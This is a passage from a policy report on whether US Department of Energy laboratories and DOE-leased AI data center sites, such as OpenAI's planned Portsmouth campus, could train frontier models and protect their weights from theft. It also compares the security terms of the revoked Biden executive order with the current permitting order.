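DOE would also need much more computing hardware to host frontier training. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system for Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Solstice would be the largest AI supercomputer at any DOE laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). It would have nearly 40 times as many processors as Venado, but the AI company xAI had already built a cluster of 100,000 older-generation Nvidia processors in 2024.

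The computing used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year, according to RAND. If that growth continued, a machine just large enough for frontier training when DOE ordered it would provide a fifth of the necessary computing a year later and a twenty-fifth after two years. DOE could run the machine for longer to make up some of the difference, but a laboratory would still have to keep buying hardware at the pace of the leading companies.

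Solstice would not provide secure hosting, because DOE intends it for open science and Argonne is preparing thousands of researchers to use its new systems.

Supporters can answer that a secure facility does not have to match a company's entire computing capacity, because running one unreleased model for a few users takes far fewer processors than training it or serving the public. That is a reason to start with inference, as Nevo proposes, and leave training for a much more expensive second stage.

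Even a facility large enough for training would protect only part of what rivals want, because they also want to know how developers build their models. Some of this knowledge may be worth more than any single set of weights. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to almost tripling computing power each year.

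Someone who learns a better training method can use it in every later model, whereas stealing weights gets them only one model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's judgments of its answers. A rival that learned this method before its publication could have made every language model it trained more useful.

DeepSeek's progress shows how much good methods can make up for a shortage of hardware. RAND notes that DeepSeek's models competed with leading US ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek developed some of these methods itself, so its success is not evidence of theft.

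Even a major advance of this kind can leak in conversation. RAND gives the example of the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The experts RAND consulted also rated human intelligence (getting secrets from people) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

Brundage accepts that protecting most research secrets would cost too much, but thinks the weights are worth guarding. A rival that learns a method must find the chips, data, engineers and money to use it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. Some methods also lose their value within weeks as others discover them. RAND therefore considers it reasonable for a company to protect its weights at SL4 but its ideas only at SL2, on a scale of five security levels.

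Securing model weights at a national laboratory would do more to slow a rival state that is short of advanced chips, because that state would struggle to train its own version of a model even if it knew how. A state with plenty of chips could recruit one of the researchers to help it train its own version instead of stealing the weights.

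## The DOE sites chosen for AI data centers, and what they would protect

Since 2025, DOE has been offering land to companies that want to build AI data centers. President Biden ordered the program six days before leaving office and wanted tenants to protect model weights in return for a site. President Trump revoked that order six months later, and its replacement requires no such protection. The security of the planned data centers will therefore depend on the terms of each lease and on what tenants choose to do.

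### Security duties under the Biden order

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease for "frontier AI data centers". It defined these as data centers capable of developing a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its time.

Applicants would have to describe the training they planned to do on the site and submit a plan of "lab-security measures". These are steps to protect the data center and the information in it from physical, cyber and other threats, including rules on access for people and materials. The departments would weigh these plans alongside 15 other criteria, such as financing, energy efficiency and labor standards.

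Section 4(h) set out what the leases themselves should require. Four of its terms concerned security and government oversight:

- Tenants would follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, which would cover model weights.
- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site for national security risks.
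- They would report who was financing the data center and the models in it, and limit the role of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary objected to on national security grounds.
- They would give the government access to their models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates.

The Defense Department also had a year to write rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. DOE would then impose much the same rules on its own tenants, as far as the law allowed.

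Even with these terms, a lease would have fallen well short of SL5. The order specified no security level and left Commerce Department officials to choose among existing standards, and nobody had yet published an engineering standard for SL5. The hardware rules had to match the "high-impact" tier of the federal program that approves cloud services. That program covers only unclassified information. Tenants could own their data centers, and the government would have used their models as a customer without taking custody of the weights.

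On July 23, 2025, President Trump revoked the whole order. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which replaced it, mainly aims to speed up construction. It directs DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites to developers, and it promises large projects financial support and quicker environmental reviews. It does not require developers to protect weights or to let the government evaluate or access models. Protecting national security is only one of several ways a project can qualify for help. DOE can still write security terms into a lease, but the new order does not require it to. The voluntary testing arrangement that President Trump ordered in June 2026 applies to certain models wherever a company trains them, so it does not replace the missing requirements for DOE's tenants.

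### Five sites and their outcomes

DOE named 16 candidate sites in April 2025, while the Biden order was still in force, and narrowed the list to four on July 24, the day after the order's revocation. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. DOE hoped to choose private partners by the end of 2025.

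Of the four chosen sites, Idaho is a national laboratory, and Oak Ridge and Savannah River each contain one. The fourth, Paducah, is a former uranium enrichment plant that shut in 2013. Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio, was among the 16 candidates, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, but not among the four. DOE announced a project there in March 2026, and it is now by far the largest of the five, measured in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power.

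| Site | National laboratory there? | Plan | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | No | 10 GW, developed by SB Energy | OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW; early site clearing |
| Paducah | No | 1.8 GW, developed by Brookfield, with power from NextEra | DOE announced the developers in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Yes | 1 GW, developed by Amentum | NNSA chose Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
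| Oak Ridge | Yes | Two parcels, 245 acres in all | DOE has turned down all proposals for now |
| Idaho | Yes | About 44,000 acres identified | DOE sought proposals in September 2025 and appears not to have chosen a developer |

The two projects that have advanced furthest are at the two sites without a laboratory. At Oak Ridge, one parcel lay just west of the national laboratory and the other included part of the site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. DOE received proposals for both parcels by its deadline of December 1, 2025. DOE spokesman Ben Williams later said the department was turning the proposals down for now to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). Williams said DOE had not decided whether Oak Ridge would host large data centers in future.

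Savannah River is the only laboratory site where DOE is known to have picked a developer. Under the plan described by NNSA (2026), Amentum, an engineering contractor, would build the data center and about 2 GW of generating capacity, powered first by natural gas and later by nuclear energy. NNSA stressed that it had not awarded a final lease. Any agreement would depend on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. NNSA did not explain what the security evaluation would cover.

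### What DOE asks of developers

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) summarizes the terms of the Idaho solicitation, the first under President Trump. US companies could apply for one or more long-term leases and would pay for, build, operate and eventually dismantle everything themselves. DOE would judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability, and plans for meeting regulatory and permitting requirements. It would give priority to data centers paired with new kinds of energy generation and storage, such as advanced nuclear reactors.

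This summary does not mention security clearances, guarded perimeters, foreign tenants or model weights. The full solicitation may set rules on some of these, and a lease could add more. But the criteria DOE publicized are about whether a tenant is solvent and can supply power. The Biden order would have required applicants to explain their security measures before DOE chose among them.

DOE's announcements for Portsmouth and Paducah likewise focus on electricity, jobs and investment. They say the projects will strengthen national security, mainly by helping the United States win the AI race, but do not discuss how to prevent model theft.

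DOE invited only US companies to apply in Idaho, but such a rule would not determine who may finance a data center or rent space in it. SB Energy, the developer at Portsmouth, belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese group. The plan there also relies on $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for gas plants, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Japan is a close ally, so its involvement is not in itself a sign of danger. But under the Biden order, SB Energy would have had to report such investments, and DOE could have restricted any investor it considered a risk.

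### OpenAI at Portsmouth

Portsmouth is the only project with a named AI company as tenant. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 GW of computing capacity there for 20 years. It wants the capacity partly for "frontier training" and partly to meet demand for its products. If the plan goes ahead, OpenAI could create and store some of its most valuable weights on DOE land or beside it.

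DOE would have little to do with guarding the data centers. According to the Department of Energy (2026), it is leasing land to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which will build the campus. SB Energy will own and operate the data centers and lease them to OpenAI. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes DOE's contribution as part of the framework for real estate and redevelopment. If DOE wanted OpenAI to meet a security standard, it would probably have to put the standard in its own lease and require SB Energy to include it in OpenAI's.

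In its announcement, OpenAI makes detailed promises about electricity costs, water, local hiring and community grants, and it will publish a yearly report on these subjects. The announcement does not mention the security of model weights. OpenAI may be planning strong protection that it prefers not to describe, but nothing it or DOE has announced commits it to a particular level.

Much of the campus may not be on federal land. OpenAI says SB Energy is developing both private land and cleaned-up land that DOE controls. In a federal permitting notice, SB Energy said the data center complex would be on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site and that it was not then asking for DOE's help with permits. In June, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026), from the Ohio broadcaster WOUB, reported a state application for private land. By August,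 the state applications identified a little over 1,000 private acres for data centers and related infrastructure, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on the old plant site, according to WOUB's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026).

The location matters because the duties in the Biden order applied to federal sites. Even if a future president restored those duties, a tenant could keep its weights in a building outside the site boundary, where a DOE lease might not apply.

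DOE has named developers for Paducah and Savannah River, but no AI company. Brookfield is an investment firm and Amentum is a contractor, and neither is known for developing frontier models. Their eventual tenants might train such models or only run finished ones for ordinary customers. Until a lease is signed, DOE can still add security terms. Savannah River is probably the best place to do so, because NNSA is the landlord and already protects nuclear material there. But a data center there would also be closest to weapons work, which adds risk.

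### Whether the sites will be ready in time

The Biden order set a target of full operation by the end of 2027. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth, a tenth of its share, in 2028, and the buildout will continue through 2032. The Paducah campus should be complete in 2031. Companies will train several more generations of models before these sites are finished, and will have to keep their weights somewhere else.

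Data centers that open late may still be useful, because developers can install current chips when each phase opens. OpenAI's 20-year lease suggests that it expects to need the space for a long time. The schedule is a stronger reason to doubt that these sites could protect models in the next year or two.

It also means someone would have to decide on strong security soon, because the shielding and unbroken walls in the 2026 draft SL5 standard are easier to include in a design than to add to a finished data center. If the first Portsmouth buildings go up as ordinary commercial data centers, upgrading them to SL5 later could be slow and expensive.

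The dates could slip as well. The advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined satellite images from late October and early November for its newsletter, *Route 23, Ohio*, and found cleared land near the first two planned buildings but no foundations. The newsletter also quotes SB Energy's November filing with financial regulators, which describes the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed". The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that the company might delay selling shares to the public until 2027.

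The project's power supply and financing partly answer these doubts. The first 800 megawatts will draw largely on the existing grid, so they do not have to wait for the gas plants. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, has prepaid $1.5 billion for SB Energy shares and guaranteed up to $105 billion of the tenant's obligations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The later phases are less certain.

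Local officials are still negotiating too. In November 2026, Pike County (2026) asked residents to comment on draft terms under which SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes if it completed all 17 planned buildings. The company would owe only $120 million of that if no building was operating.

### Contamination, power and local opposition

Decades of uranium enrichment polluted both Paducah and Portsmouth. DOE has projected that cleaning up Paducah will take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The work includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. If both schedules hold, the data center will open 34 years before the cleanup ends.

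DOE replies that companies can reuse parts of a site while cleanup continues elsewhere. SB Energy has also agreed to pay for faster cleanup at Portsmouth, a benefit the government would not get from an empty site. Even so, a particular parcel may still not be ready for construction. Contamination may be one reason to start on private land, though SB Energy has not said so.

The 10 GW campus at Portsmouth would need as much electricity as about 7.5 million homes, by the rule of thumb ABC News cites that 1 GW can supply about 750,000. Opponents of data centers fear that other customers will end up paying for new power lines and plants. DOE answers that SB Energy will cover $4.2 billion of transmission work and will pay for its power supply whether or not it uses the power. At Paducah, DOE promises more generation than the campus needs, with the surplus going to the regional grid (*Energy Department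 Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). When DOE made that promise, Kentucky's regulators still had to approve the agreement to supply power.

Natural gas would supply most of the new electricity, about 9.2 GW at Portsmouth and 2 GW at Paducah. The Biden order would have required tenants to match their consumption, hour by hour, with new clean power. Gas plants would have counted only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The replacement order dropped this condition along with the security duties.

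OpenAI says the Portsmouth cooling system will recirculate its water and that, once the system is filled, the campus should need about as much water as an office building with a similar number of workers. SB Energy acknowledges in its own filing that the initial filling will take significant volumes. Outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's comparison, but the company has promised to publish the expected water use once the design is final.

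Anderson and Roane counties, near Oak Ridge, have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. These do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules. DOE's only stated reason for setting aside the Oak Ridge proposals was that it wanted to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky, so there is no direct evidence that the moratoriums influenced its decision.
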